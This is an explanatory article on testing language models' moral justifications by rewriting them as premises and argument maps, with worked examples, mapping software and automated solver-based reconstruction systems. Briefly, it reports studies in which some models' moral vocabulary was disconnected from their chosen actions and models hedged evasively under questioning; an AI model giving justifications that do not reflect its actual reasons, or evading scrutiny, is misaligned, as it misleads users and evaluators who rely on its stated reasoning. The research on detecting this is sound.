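# Reconstructing a language model's moral justification as premises and argument maps to test its soundness

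## What does it mean to test a model's moral justification for soundness?

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually justifies its answer to a moral question by giving reasons. To test that justification for soundness, a reviewer rewrites it as a list of premises leading to a conclusion, then checks whether the conclusion follows from the premises and whether the premises are true. Philosophers have long done this with one another's writing, but few people have yet done it with models' moral answers, so much of the evidence on how well it works comes from other kinds of argument.

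Testing a model's justification matters because its verdict reveals little about the quality of the reasons behind it. Suppose a woman has promised to help her sister move house on Saturday, and a friend then offers her a concert ticket for the same day. She asks two models what to do, and both tell her to help her sister. The first says this is because she promised. The second writes that concerts come and go, while family is the thread that runs through a whole life. The second reason is poor, though it may be more moving, because it would equally oblige her to give up any concert whenever any relative asked for anything. An evaluator who scores only verdicts gives both models full marks, and Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* that most evaluators do this.

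Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, cite experiments in which models were more persuasive than prepared human debaters, and infer that readers may struggle to spot a model's bad justification. They distinguish moral performance (giving the right output) from moral competence (giving it because of the considerations that matter morally). *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), a study of 13 models, found the vocabulary of mature moral reasoning almost everywhere, but in some models it was disconnected from the actions they chose.

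Zhu and Lazar (2026) are more optimistic in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*. They divide moral reasoning into finding the relevant facts, turning them into considerations, weighing those considerations and recommending an action. They asked models to list what a good analysis of a dilemma should cover, and compared the lists with ones that philosophers had written for the same 100 cases. Three frontier models captured 84 to 89% of the philosophers' points, while their ordinary answers to the same dilemmas scored only 68 to 72%. So a model can give a thin justification even when it could have named the missing considerations if asked. I would treat the 84 to 89% figure with some caution, though.

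Mistral 7B, a small and much older model, captured 86%. One of the frontier models captured less, which suggests that the comparison is lenient.

### The parts of an argument

An argument is a set of claims in which some, the premises, are meant to support another, the conclusion. "You promised your sister, so you ought to help her" has one stated premise, the promise, and a moral conclusion. An argument is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever all the premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and all its premises are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) gives these standard definitions.

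As it stands, the promise argument is not valid. Somebody could agree that she promised and still deny that she ought to help, because he thinks promises bind nobody. Written out in full, the argument has another premise:

1. You promised to help your sister move on Saturday.
2. People ought to keep their promises.
3. Therefore, you ought to help your sister move on Saturday.

Line 2 is an implicit premise, an unstated claim that the argument depends on. It is also a bridging premise, because it links the stated reason to the moral conclusion. Some implicit premises don't make that link. If the model had written "she asked you in March and you said yes", the reader would have to supply the claim that saying yes amounted to a promise, and that claim contains no moral principle.

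A reviewer can make the second model's justification valid too, by adding the bridging premise that people ought to put any request from a relative ahead of any passing pleasure. Hardly anyone would accept that premise, so the argument is valid but unsound.

Lines 1 and 2 are linked premises, which means they support the conclusion only together. If the first model had added that the sister has nobody else to ask, that would be a convergent premise, one that supports the conclusion independently of the promise. The friend's disappointment is a pro tanto reason to go to the concert, meaning a reason that others can outweigh. An argument map shows these relations with boxes and lines. The conclusion goes in a box at the top. One line joins it to the promise and the promise-keeping principle together, another joins it to the sister having nobody else to ask, and a third, in a different colour,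 marks the friend's disappointment as a reason against it.

### Why reconstruction comes first

A reviewer can test a model's moral justification for soundness by identifying the argument, then checking whether the conclusion follows from the premises and whether the premises are true. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the steps in critical thinking textbooks as identifying an argument, reconstructing it and evaluating it, in that order. Reconstructing an argument means writing out every premise, stated or not, and showing how the premises connect.

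The premises have to be listed before the argument can be tested, because validity is a relation between a particular list of premises and a conclusion. The promise argument is valid only if the list includes line 2, even though the model's words are the same either way. Checking whether the premises are true also requires the list. A reviewer who has not written down the principle will confirm that the woman made the promise but won't examine the principle itself, which is the claim people might dispute.

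The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* gives a real example in which a co-ordinator for the Humane Society, an animal welfare organisation, supported prison for an organiser of dog fights, arguing that the usual minor penalties would not deter enough. The argument depends on two unstated premises, that penalties ought to deter and that prison would deter better. Without disputing anything the co-ordinator said, a critic who thinks punishment should aim at restitution rejects the first premise, and a criminologist with contrary data might reject the second.

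Unstated premises seem to be common. Ryu and colleagues ran an automated system over 3,175 arguments from sources including debating handbooks, newspaper debates and model-written text. The system produced about eight premises per argument, and 41% of the premises were implicit. That share is a rough guide at best, because it partly reflects how the system fills gaps and the collection covers far more than moral justifications.

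Kierans and colleagues show how the list helps a reviewer, using an argument about the experience machine, an imaginary device that guarantees its user maximum pleasure and no pain but cuts her off from reality. One premise is that refusing the machine would be irrational if pleasure and pain were all that mattered. Another is that refusing it is not irrational. A third is that friendship, knowledge and achievement have intrinsic value apart from the pleasure they produce, which explains why refusing is not irrational. The conclusion is that pleasure is not the only thing of intrinsic value.

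The conclusion follows from the first two premises alone, provided that "mattering" means having intrinsic value. The third premise already contains the conclusion, so it can't persuade anyone who doubts that conclusion. Without it, most of the dispute is about whether refusing the machine is rational. A committed hedonist, who holds that only pleasure is good in itself, will answer that refusing is natural but mistaken. If the argument had been written as a flowing paragraph, the explanation about friendship would probably have looked like the strongest part.

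### From "is" to "ought"

Moral justifications often state only facts and leave out the principle that connects them to the conclusion. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, gave the classic objection to this. *Mind the Is-Ought Gap* (Singer, 2015) quotes the passage in which Hume complains that writers on morality reason for a while about what is the case and then shift, without notice, to what ought to be. He wants them to explain "how this new relation can be a deduction from others, which are entirely different". Philosophers usually take him to mean that descriptive facts alone never entail an "ought". A reconstruction therefore adds the missing principle as a bridging premise.

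The claim is false when stated without qualification. The logician Arthur Prior noticed that from "Tea-drinking is common in England" it follows validly that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot, because an either-or statement is true whenever one half of it is. Singer replies that nobody in a real moral argument would offer this one. A person who accepts the premise learns nothing from the conclusion about what anyone ought to do. He therefore limits the claim to arguments whose moral conclusion bears on the possibilities the premises describe. The limited claim is enough for a reviewer of models, since a user who asks for moral advice wants to know what to do in the situation she has described.

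Words with a moral principle built into their meaning cause more practical trouble. Singer discusses an invented verb, "to flurg", which means to do something one ought not do in front of children. "Lauren is in front of children" then entails that Lauren ought not flurg, without any moral premise. He suggests that "obnoxious" works in much the same way, since it both describes behaviour as loud or unrelenting and condemns it. If a model writes that going to the concert would "betray" the sister, the sentence reads like a statement of fact, but the verb also condemns the act. The reviewer has to write one premise for what the woman would be doing and another for the principle that makes it wrong.

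### Arguments that a new fact can defeat

On Saturday morning the woman's son breaks his arm. She still promised, and she ought to be at the hospital.

Strict validity does not allow for this, because adding a premise to a valid argument never makes it invalid. Logicians call this property monotonicity. If the three-line argument was valid on Friday, it is still valid on Saturday, and the reviewer has to conclude that line 2 was false all along, since people ought to break some promises. He can weaken line 2 to "People ought normally to keep their promises", which is true, but then the conclusion no longer follows, because this Saturday may not be normal. Either way the argument is unsound, and much of the moral advice that sensible people give each other would fail the same test.

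Arguments like this are defeasible, meaning they give real support that further information can remove. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on argument, the view that most everyday reasoning is defeasible is becoming more accepted, though some philosophers still treat deductive validity as the main criterion of a correct argument. Those who want to keep validity as the criterion can add the premise "If these premises are true, then the conclusion is true", which makes any argument valid. Ryu and colleagues adopt this method from earlier work in informal logic. But it makes terrible arguments valid too, and asking whether the added premise is true amounts to asking whether the original reasons were good enough.

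The main alternative standard is cogency. A cogent argument has premises that are acceptable (reasonable to believe), relevant (they lend the conclusion some support) and sufficient (together they lend it enough). Acceptability replaces truth partly because it is unclear whether moral claims can be true or false in the ordinary sense, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on informal logic notes. Sufficiency suits arguments that combine several reasons, none of them decisive. Informal logicians call these conductive arguments, and a justification that weighs several pro tanto reasons is structured much like one. By this standard, the first model's justification was cogent on Friday, but the news about the broken arm made its premises insufficient. The second model's premises are acceptable enough, since concerts do come and go, but they are barely relevant to Saturday and far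 from sufficient.

Henselmans and colleagues applied these criteria to nine models on 200 dilemmas chosen because they have no obviously right answer. A judge model identified the argument pattern in each response and asked the critical questions that go with it, such as whether an action would really bring about the value it appeals to. The model under test answered, and two judge models scored its defence. About 18% of the scored defences failed at least one criterion. Relevance failures stayed below 0.5% for every model and acceptability failures were also rare, so nearly all the failures were of sufficiency.

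Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3, produced about two thirds of the failures, so the pattern is less general than the overall rate suggests. Low scores were also associated with hedging. Under questioning, models tended to qualify their claims without withdrawing them, and the scoring could not distinguish justified qualifications from evasive ones. The study scored defences under questioning, not justifications rewritten as premises. If its result also applies to those justifications, a reviewer who only checks whether each stated premise is true will miss most of the flaws.

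Cogency is harder to check than validity. A program can prove that a conclusion follows from a list of premises, but there is no such proof that the premises give it enough support, and careful reviewers can disagree about how much a promise weighs against a friend's disappointment. The two judge models in the study agreed in 89.6% of cases on whether a defence had failed. But failures were so rare that two judges assigning them at random at the overall rate would already agree about 70% of the time.

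## How do philosophers turn prose into numbered premises and an argument map?

Someone has to write down a model's premises before a reviewer can judge whether they are true or sufficient, and philosophers mostly do this by hand. Brun and Betz (2016), in *Analysing practical argumentation*, describe four operations. The analyst deletes material that does not contribute to the argument, reformulates unclear statements, rearranges the premises and conclusion into a standard order, and adds anything missing. Davies, Barnett and van Gelder, in *Using Computer-Aided Argument Mapping to Teach Reasoning*, break the work into eight smaller steps for students. Both guides deal with human arguments, such as policy debates and letters to the editor, but the method does not depend on who wrote the passage.

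An invented example will show the steps. A user writes that her friend's partner is cheating and asks a model whether to say anything. The model answers:

> You should tell your friend that her partner is cheating. She would want to know, and she is about to buy a house with him on a false belief. Keeping quiet would spare her pain now, but it would make you complicit in the deception.

The reconstructor has to make thirteen choices to turn the three-sentence answer into a list and a map. Each choice is numbered in brackets where it comes up.

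### Finding the conclusion

Philosophers look for the conclusion first, because they can't tell which sentences are premises until they know what those sentences support. Brun and Betz point out that a sentence is a premise because of its role, not its form or content. In much the same way, a sentence is an answer only if somebody has asked a question.

Words such as "therefore" and "because" help readers identify arguments, but they can mislead. In one example, a speaker says that Sally was hungry earlier, so that is why she is eating a sandwich now. The "so" introduces an explanation of why Sally is eating, not an argument that she is. Davies and colleagues, who give this example, advise students to ask what the point of the passage is.

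Some passages have no clear point. Brun and Betz quote a debating handbook's case against nuclear energy, which cites a 1950s promise that nuclear electricity would be too cheap to meter, then notes that taxpayers still subsidise it. That might show that nuclear power costs too much, or only that its advocates make bad predictions. Other writers leave out the conclusion, and Brun and Betz have to supply it. For example, the animal ethicist Peter Singer argues that either an animal is unlike us, and a psychologist has no reason to experiment on it, or it is like us, and he ought not to treat it in ways that would be outrageous with a person.

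The cheating passage is easier because its opening sentence is its conclusion. But the word "should" could express a moral verdict or just advice on how to keep a friend. Brun and Betz recommend stating the perspective, such as moral or legal, because the law can require an act that morality leaves optional. In the reconstruction below, "should" expresses a moral verdict (choice 1).

### Stating each claim separately

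People who write arguments usually want to do more than argue. The textbook chapter *Reconstruction* notes that a blogger or columnist also wants to catch readers' attention and keep them interested, perhaps outraged, to the end. Anyone reconstructing the argument has to remove whatever serves only those aims. Davies and colleagues reconstruct a letter claiming that dogs make better pets than cats. They drop asides such as "who'd disagree with that?" and merge the claims that you can play with dogs and that you can't play with cats, because both make the same point.

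The cheating passage has no padding, and its only claim that doesn't support telling the friend is the concession that keeping quiet would spare her pain. The reconstruction keeps this concession (choice 2) because it is a pro tanto reason against telling her. The conclusion is still that she should be told, so the argument depends on the other reasons outweighing this one.

The passage makes five explicit claims:

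- You should tell your friend that her partner is cheating.
- She would want to know.
- She is about to buy a house with him on a false belief.
- Keeping quiet would spare her pain now.
- Keeping quiet would make you complicit in the deception.

Each line of a list, or box in a map, should hold a single claim, since each claim needs its own support. Davies and colleagues give the example "Socrates is a man but he is not famous", which combines a true claim with a false one. *Handy hints for making arguments*, a guide to drawing argument maps, allows a rare exception when a reason supports two claims together but neither alone.

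The claim about the house needs splitting because it includes both that the friend is buying the house and that one of her beliefs is false. The belief is unnamed, but in the reconstruction it is interpreted as the belief that her partner is not cheating on her (choice 3). "On a false belief" could mean only that she holds the belief while she buys the house, but in the reconstruction it is interpreted as meaning that she buys it because of the belief (choice 4).

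If that belief is false, her partner is cheating. The model takes the cheating as given from the user's question and doesn't assert it separately. Brun and Betz warn against listing everything an argument takes for granted, because even complete arguments presuppose a great deal. This presupposition still gets its own line (choice 5) because the user may only suspect the cheating, and a reviewer who checks whether the premises are true should notice that.

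Every claim also has to make sense on its own, so "she" becomes "your friend" and "keeping quiet" becomes "not telling your friend about the cheating". The wording should stay the same from line to line, even where good prose would vary it, so that readers can easily see when two lines are about the same thing.

Ambiguous words cause more trouble. Brun and Betz worry mainly about equivocation, where an expression changes its meaning between premises and the argument only seems valid. "Complicit" carries this risk. Like "betray" in the promise example, it both describes an act and condemns it. As a description, it could mean that the user helps the partner deceive her friend, or merely that she lets him continue. The reconstruction uses "help" (choice 6) and puts the condemnation in a separate premise. "Now" is also ambiguous, because it suggests that the pain will come later anyway. The reconstruction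 keeps the word but does not add that suggestion as a premise (choice 7).

### Grouping the reasons and adding premises

Next, the reconstructor works out which claims are linked and which are convergent. Davies and colleagues do this by asking whether the conclusion could still follow if one of the claims were missing or false. In their example, somebody argues for a holiday in Rome because the city is beautiful, and because a visit to relatives is overdue and the trip would allow one. Rome's beauty is a reason by itself, so it is convergent with the rest of the argument. The overdue visit is a reason to go to Rome only if the trip would allow it, so those two claims are linked.

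The friend's wish to know and her false belief about the house purchase would each support telling her without the other, so the reconstruction treats them as convergent reasons (choice 8), though the model could have meant that she would want to know because she is buying a house. The reconstruction also treats complicity as a further reason for telling her (choice 9). The "but" before that claim allows a narrower reading, in which complicity only answers the point about pain.

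None of these reasons leads to a moral conclusion without another premise. Mapping courses teach two checks that show where a premise is missing. Under the Rabbit Rule, any significant term in the conclusion must appear in at least one premise. Reasoning Lab's *Rabbit Rule*, part of an online tutorial, explains that the name comes from the idea that nobody can pull a rabbit out of a hat without first putting it in. Under the Holding Hands Rule, explained in Reasoning Lab's *Holding Hands*, any significant term that appears in a premise but not in the conclusion must appear in another premise.

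In the inference "Your friend would want to know about the cheating, so there is a reason to tell her about it," the phrase "reason to tell" appears in the conclusion but not in the premise, which breaks the Rabbit Rule. "Would want to know" appears only in the premise, which breaks the Holding Hands Rule. The missing premise should therefore contain both phrases, as in "If a friend would want to know something, that is a reason to tell her."

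In moral arguments, the Rabbit Rule is also a quick test for the unexplained move from "is" to "ought" that Hume objected to, because "ought" and "should" are significant terms.

An argument can pass both checks and still be invalid, as in "All cats are mammals, all dogs are mammals, so all cats are dogs." Prior's inference about tea and New Zealanders is valid but breaks the Rabbit Rule. The checks also don't determine the wording of a missing premise. Reasoning Lab's *Using Rabbit* says the rule provides strong clues, but the student still has to think of a suitable sentence.

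Brun and Betz suggest starting from the "logical minimum", the same if-then premise that Ryu and colleagues add, but they treat it only as a first draft. For the friend's wish, the minimum is "If your friend would want to know about the cheating, that is a reason to tell her about it", though hardly anyone holds a moral principle about one particular friend.

Brun and Betz take their own example from the economist John Harsanyi, who attacked the maximin principle, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He argued that a New Yorker who followed it would choose a tedious job in New York over a wonderful one in Chicago, because the plane to Chicago might crash. The logical minimum would mention only those two jobs, but Brun and Betz write a general statement of maximin because it is a more plausible version of the principle. The cheating reconstruction likewise uses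 general principles, which cover any friend but not strangers (choice 10).

The step to the final verdict needs the most care. The reconstruction treats each principle as giving only a pro tanto reason, which other reasons can outweigh, and adds the premise that the reasons for telling the friend weigh more (choice 11). The simpler premise "If there is a reason to tell a friend something, you should tell her" would not work, because her pain is a reason not to tell her, and the same reasoning would imply that the user should also keep quiet.

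Brun and Betz include a similar condition in one of their decision principles, the general premises they use to get from facts and norms to a verdict on an act. Under that principle, a person must not violate someone's prima facie right (one that other rights can override) unless refraining would endanger weightier rights.

### A first reconstruction

Square brackets mark implicit premises, following the usual convention in argument maps. The numbers after each conclusion show which lines it follows from.

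1. Your friend would want to know about the cheating.
2. [If a friend would want to know about something, that is a reason to tell her about it.]
3. So your friend's wish to know is a reason to tell her about the cheating (from 1 and 2).
4. Your friend is about to buy a house with her partner because she believes that he is not cheating on her.
5. [Your friend's partner is cheating on her.]
6. [Buying a house with somebody is a major commitment.]
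7. [If a friend is about to make a major commitment because of a false belief, that is a reason to tell her the truth.]
8. So your friend's false belief is a reason to tell her about the cheating (from 4 to 7).
9. Not telling your friend about the cheating would help her partner to deceive her.
10. [If not telling a friend about something would help somebody to deceive her, that is a reason to tell her about it.]
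11. So the help you would give her partner is a reason to tell your friend about the cheating (from 9 and 10).
12. Not telling your friend about the cheating would spare her pain now.
13. [If not telling a friend about something would spare her pain, that is a reason not to tell her about it.]
14. So the pain you would spare your friend is a reason not to tell her about the cheating (from 12 and 13).
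15. [The reasons in lines 3, 8 and 11 together outweigh the reason in line 14 and any other reason not to tell your friend about the cheating.]
16. [If the reasons to do something outweigh the reasons not to do it, you morally ought to do it.]
17. So you morally ought to tell your friend about the cheating (from 3, 8, 11 and 14 to 16).

The model stated four of the twelve premises, and the reconstructor supplied the other eight. Some of the additions hardly matter. For example, line 6 is there only to keep "major commitment" from appearing in line 7 alone, which would break the Holding Hands Rule. Line 15 matters more because it contains the model's judgement about how much each reason weighs, and the model gave no argument for that judgement.

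Line 16 is open to dispute because many philosophers think that some acts are admirable without being required. If they are right, the stronger reasons can favour an act that nobody is obliged to do.

### Checking the result against the passage

The reconstructor then goes back to the model's words. Brun and Betz ask for accuracy, which means being able to defend each line from the wording and context, and for charity, which means presuming that the argument is good until something counts against that. Adding a premise usually makes the reconstruction more charitable but somewhat less accurate. How much accuracy a reconstructor should give up depends on the goal. Some analysts want to know exactly what an author argued, while others want the best argument they can build along roughly the same lines.

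The model mentioned only one reason for silence, so a closer paraphrase than line 15 would be that the three reasons outweigh the pain. But the conclusion would not follow from that paraphrase, because the user might have some other reason to keep quiet, such as a promise to the person who told her about the affair. Adding the words "and any other reason" makes the conclusion follow, but it attributes to the model a claim about reasons it never mentioned (choice 12).

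Brun and Betz judge an added premise by whether someone defending the position could accept it in that context, not by whether the reconstructor believes it. If the premise is too strong for any defender to accept, the reconstructor should withdraw it and may have to report that the argument is weak.

The reconstructor often has to return to an earlier stage to fix a problem found at this one. Brun (2014), in *Reconstructing Arguments*, describes the tasks as linked by feedback loops, with goals that partly conflict. He models the process on reflective equilibrium, a method in which people adjust their principles and their particular judgements until the two fit. Several of the choices above could reasonably have been made differently, and the section on how much the reconstructor's choices change the verdict compares the results.

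### Drawing the map

In the style that Davies and colleagues teach, the conclusion, line 17, goes in a box at the top. Three groups of boxes hang below it on green lines, and each group gives one reason to tell the friend. The left group contains lines 1 and 2, the middle group lines 4 to 7, and the right group lines 9 and 10. A shaded area surrounds each group to show that its premises are linked. A fourth group, containing lines 12 and 13, hangs from a red line because it counts against the conclusion.

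Lines 3, 8, 11 and 14 need no boxes, because the coloured lines express them. This map also has no box for lines 15 and 16 (choice 13). It shows three reasons on one side and one on the other, but leaves out the claim that the three weigh more. Brun and Betz reject counting the reasons on each side, because one argument can override a dozen opposing ones. They add that a map only shows which claims a person has to choose between and provides no procedure for weighing reasons.

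They also draw coarser maps, in which each box holds a whole argument. One argument supports another if its conclusion is, or entails, one of the other's premises, and attacks it if its conclusion contradicts one of them. By this definition, the argument about pain attacks nothing in the reconstruction, because its conclusion, that there is a reason not to tell the friend, is consistent with every other line. The red line in the first map therefore marks a weaker relation, in which a consideration counts against a verdict without contradicting anything said for it.

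### Tools for mapping

Van Gelder developed Rationale, a program that lets a user draw the first map much as described. It shows reasons in green, objections in red and replies to objections in orange. Linked premises share shading, and icons mark the kind of evidence at which a line of argument stops. Davies and colleagues, who include van Gelder, call it one of the easiest programs to teach with. A Dutch company, Kritisch Denken BV, now owns Rationale, which requires a subscription.

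Davies and colleagues recommend MindMup, an online program with an argument-mapping mode, as a free alternative to Rationale. Users can put definitions and background in attached notes to keep them out of the argument itself. The chapter by Davies and colleagues and Rationale's store listing, *Argument mapping editor*, describe what these programs do but not when they were last updated, so a teacher should check before building a course around either.

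Argunet let users draw maps of whole debates and share them through a server. The files for SourceForge's *Argunet 2.0* date from April 2013. The software directory AlternativeTo's *argunet editor* lists the program as discontinued in October 2018, with Argdown as its successor.

Argdown is a program that draws an argument map from an argument typed as plain text. It is still used and maintained, and Argdown's *Release Notes 2026* (2026) announce version 2.0, released in April after a new team spent more than a year renovating the code. Argdown's *The Syntax* explains that premises go in a numbered list with a row of hyphens above each conclusion, so the seventeen lines above would need little change. Users can give two differently worded sentences the same title to show that they make the same claim. They can also mark one argument as supporting, attacking or undercutting another, where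 undercutting means challenging the step from the other argument's premises to its conclusion.

Argdown has a strict mode and a loose mode, which treat a minus sign between two statements differently. In strict mode, it means that the statements can't both be true. That would misrepresent the model's justification, which includes both the concession that silence would spare the friend pain and the conclusion that the user should speak. In loose mode, the default, the minus sign means only that one statement attacks the other, which is closer to the concession's role in the justification.

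Surovell's *Argumentation.io* presents his team's web program, which works with screen readers and draws each inference as its own box. Users can attach objections to that box. Suppose somebody agrees that the friend would want to know but denies that this gives anyone a reason to tell her. He has to object to the inference if the map omits line 2, but he can deny line 2 itself if the map includes it. Brun and Betz prefer to add such premises so that critics can challenge them directly.

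ThinkerAnalytix is a teaching organisation that works with Harvard's philosophy department and trains students and teachers in argument mapping. Later evidence on critical-thinking scores is relevant to this kind of training.

Users of mapping software have to check the logic themselves. Davies and colleagues warn that mapping programs do not check whether an argument is valid, or even whether the text in a box is a claim. Argdown's parser will accept a document in which one statement is marked as both entailing another and ruling it out.

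## How do automated systems reconstruct arguments and check that they are valid?

Users of argument-mapping programs have to find the premises and check the logic themselves, and since 2025 several research groups have tried to automate that work. In the most developed systems, a language model writes out the premises of a passage, and a solver, a program that applies strict logical rules, checks whether the conclusion follows. Researchers have mostly tested these systems on peer reviews, public debates and textbook examples, not on the moral justifications that language models generate.

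### How a solver tests validity

A solver can't read English, so the argument first has to be translated into first-order logic, a formal language with symbols for things, their properties and words such as "every" and "if". In the promise argument, let h stand for helping your sister move on Saturday, P(x) for "you promised to do x" and O(x) for "you ought to do x". The argument becomes:

1. P(h)
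2. ∀x (P(x) → O(x))
3. Therefore, O(h)

Line 2 reads "for every x, if you promised to do x, then you ought to do x".

To test validity, the solver looks for a case in which all the premises are true and the conclusion is false. It adds the negation of the conclusion, ¬O(h), to the premises and tries to make all three formulas true together:

P(h), ∀x (P(x) → O(x)), ¬O(h)

No such case exists. Line 2 covers every act, including h, so it implies P(h) → O(h). Together with P(h), this implies O(h), which contradicts ¬O(h). The formulas are therefore unsatisfiable, meaning they cannot all be true together, so the argument is valid.

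If the reconstructor omits line 2, only P(h) and ¬O(h) remain. Both can be true at once, so the argument is invalid. The solver can also return the case it found, in which you promised to help but have no duty to. The reconstructor can use that case to identify what kind of premise is missing.

The solver has no information about promises or duties, so it would give the same answer whatever O(x) meant. Its proof therefore applies to the original argument only if the translation into symbols is accurate, and it doesn't establish whether people ought to keep their promises.

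### The AAR loop

Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewScore*, built a system called Automatic Argument Reconstruction (AAR) to find mistaken criticisms in peer reviews of AI papers. Some of these criticisms depend on a false premise that the reviewer never stated. AAR works in six steps:

1. A language model copies out the criticism's conclusion and stated reasons word for word.
2. Using the reviewed paper as context, the model writes a full list of premises and a conclusion. It translates them into first-order logic, with a key giving the meaning of each symbol, and sketches a proof.
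3. The model picks out the premises that the proof needs and writes a short program to run them through a solver called Z3. It also checks whether the proof is circular, meaning that the conclusion is already one of the premises.
4. If the proof is circular or Z3 finds the argument invalid, a message describing the fault goes back to step 2, and the model tries again.
5. If the argument is valid, the model translates the formulas back into English.
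6. A model compares this English version with the original criticism and judges its textual fidelity. If the version fails, the judge's reasons go back to step 2.

The loop stops when a reconstruction passes both tests. After ten rounds without a pass, AAR returns its last attempt.

The circularity check is necessary because any claim entails itself, so a model could pass the solver's validity check by listing the conclusion as a premise. Step 5 is useful because the judge reads a translation of the formulas instead of the model's first draft, so it may detect when a formula differs in meaning from the sentence it came from.

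Ryu and colleagues compared the loop with a single attempt, using Claude Sonnet 3.7 for both. Single attempts were valid 89.5% of the time, but human annotators gave them an average fidelity score of 2.91 out of 5. With the loop, every reconstruction was valid and the average fidelity score rose to 4.47. The loop took about three rounds on average, and 93.5% of its final reconstructions passed both the validity test and the model's fidelity test. The other 6.5% must have failed the fidelity test, since all of them were valid.

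Feedback can correct a reconstruction that claims more than the original argument. In one example, a reviewer suggested that some researchers could have grouped their samples differently, which might have saved computing costs and would have been interesting to see. The single attempt produced the conclusion that the researchers *should* have done this, and added the premise that they should have done anything interesting that they could have done. That argument is valid, but the reviewer didn't make it. The conclusion in AAR's version was only that the alternative would have been interesting to evaluate. The same mistake in reconstructing a moral justification would present a suggestion as a duty.

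In a less reassuring example, a reviewer complained that a paper didn't explain how a model breaks problems into parts or how it combines the answers. AAR's final version asserts only the first complaint and adds a premise that either failure is enough to support the conclusion. The argument is then valid without the second complaint. Ryu and colleagues count this version as faithful, but anyone who uses it to check the reviewer's premises will miss the one it omits. Step 3 probably caused the loss, because a proof needs only one of two convergent reasons. If the model advising the woman to help her sister had also mentioned that the sister has nobody else to ask, AAR could have dropped that reason too.

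### What GAAR adds

Ryu and colleagues found that AAR distorted arguments from outside science, often by turning inductive arguments, which generalise from cases, into deductive ones. Their generalised version, GAAR, gives the model a template for each type of argument. One set covers deduction, induction, analogy and abduction, which is inference to the best explanation. Another covers 60 everyday patterns, such as arguments from expert opinion or sunk costs. The templates make non-deductive arguments valid by adding the if-then premise described earlier. A later section covers how this affects the verdict.

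GAAR also looks for fallacies before it reconstructs an argument, and it removes premises that the proof doesn't use. It divides fidelity into three criteria. Accuracy means that the premises and conclusion don't misstate the passage, completeness means that no core premise is missing, and parsimony means that no premise is unnecessary.

Ryu and colleagues demonstrate the system on a passage about abortion. The passage's writer argues that we should allow abortion because we allow contraception and abortion is no different, since it also prevents a potential human being from developing. The writer adds that the morning-after pill is even closer to abortion.

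The fallacy detector labelled this a false equivalence, which means treating two things as alike when they differ in a way that matters. People on either side of the argument disagree about whether contraception and abortion differ in a way that matters. The label therefore presupposes an answer to that moral question before anyone has written down a premise, and GAAR passes the label to the model that writes the reconstruction.

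In the first draft, L(x) meant "we allow or should allow x". One general premise was that anything that prevents a potential human being from developing has the morally relevant property. The other was that if two things have that property and L is true of one, L is true of the other. Z3 found the argument valid, and GAAR removed an unused premise about the morning-after pill.

The proof worked partly because L had two meanings. It started from the fact that we allow contraception and ended with a claim about what we should allow, with no premise connecting the two. Hume complained about this unannounced move from "is" to "ought". Here the move was hidden in the key to the symbols, and the solver couldn't detect it because the proof used the same letter for both meanings.

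The model judging fidelity did notice that the conclusion had become a description of what we allow. It also objected that the general premises would cover abstinence, which the passage never meant to include. GAAR sent these comments back, and the next draft used S(x) for "we should allow x". In slightly shortened wording, with c for contraception and a for abortion, the final version is:

1. We allow contraception. L(c)
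2. Contraception stops a potential human being from developing. P(c)
3. Abortion stops a potential human being from developing. P(a)
4. [If both do this, they are relevantly similar in that respect.] (P(c) ∧ P(a)) → R(c, a)
5. [If they are relevantly similar in that respect and we allow contraception, we should allow abortion.] (R(c, a) ∧ L(c)) → S(a)
6. Therefore, we should allow abortion. S(a)

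The symbol ∧ means "and". Line 5 now makes the move from "is" to "ought" openly, so a reviewer can question it.

But line 5 covers only contraception and abortion, like the "logical minimum" that Brun and Betz recommend as a first draft. The judge rejected the more general principle because it had an absurd consequence for abstinence. A critic might raise the same consequence as an objection, since anyone who thinks the two cases are alike because both prevent a potential human being should explain why abstinence is different. The final version is probably closer to the passage, but it leaves out the premise the critic would most want to attack.

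### Arguments that should stay invalid

An engine that always returns a valid argument can never flag a justification as invalid. That would seriously limit a reviewer testing soundness, so GAAR treats formal fallacies (errors of logical form) differently.

One of its examples is an argument that there are no objective moral absolutes. The premises are that cultures would disagree widely about issues such as just war and punishment if there were no moral absolutes, and that cultures do disagree widely. This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, because cultures might disagree for some other reason, such as bad information. AAR would have to repair the argument to get it past the solver. When GAAR detects a formal fallacy, it instead skips the validity test and leaves the bad inference as it is. A wrong diagnosis could keep the loop running forever, so GAAR can revise the diagnosis after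 a set number of rounds.

Ryu and colleagues compared GAAR with a version that had no special treatment of fallacies, and a model judged which reconstruction was more faithful. Excluding ties, GAAR won 73.6% of the comparisons on arguments with formal fallacies, 67.1% on those with informal fallacies and 56.3% on those with none. A language model had been instructed to insert fallacies of randomly chosen standard types, so they may be easier to detect than mistakes in ordinary writing.

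### How good are the reconstructions?

The main comparison is between the version of GAAR with four argument types, AAR, and models that received only a prompt. The fidelity column gives the share of comparisons, excluding ties, that each method won against GAAR, so 50% would mean the two were equally good.

| Method | Valid | Fidelity wins against GAAR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, prompted | 39.2% | 32.1% |
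| gpt-oss-120b, prompted | 40.8% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.2, prompted, no reasoning | 51.7% | 46.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted, no reasoning | 59.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted, with reasoning | 60.8% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.2, prompted, highest reasoning setting | 80.8% | 48.8% |
| AAR | 100% | 21.4% |
| GAAR with 60 argument types | 100% | 46.5% |
| GAAR with four argument types | 100% | n/a |

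AAR and GAAR keep revising until the solver accepts the result, so their validity scores of close to 100% follow from their design and are less impressive than they look. The prompted models had no solver to correct them. GAAR's 100% can only describe arguments that went through the validity test, because a reconstruction that preserves a formal fallacy is deliberately invalid. GPT-5.2 did much better with more reasoning, and all the prompted models date from 2025, so newer ones may need a solver less.

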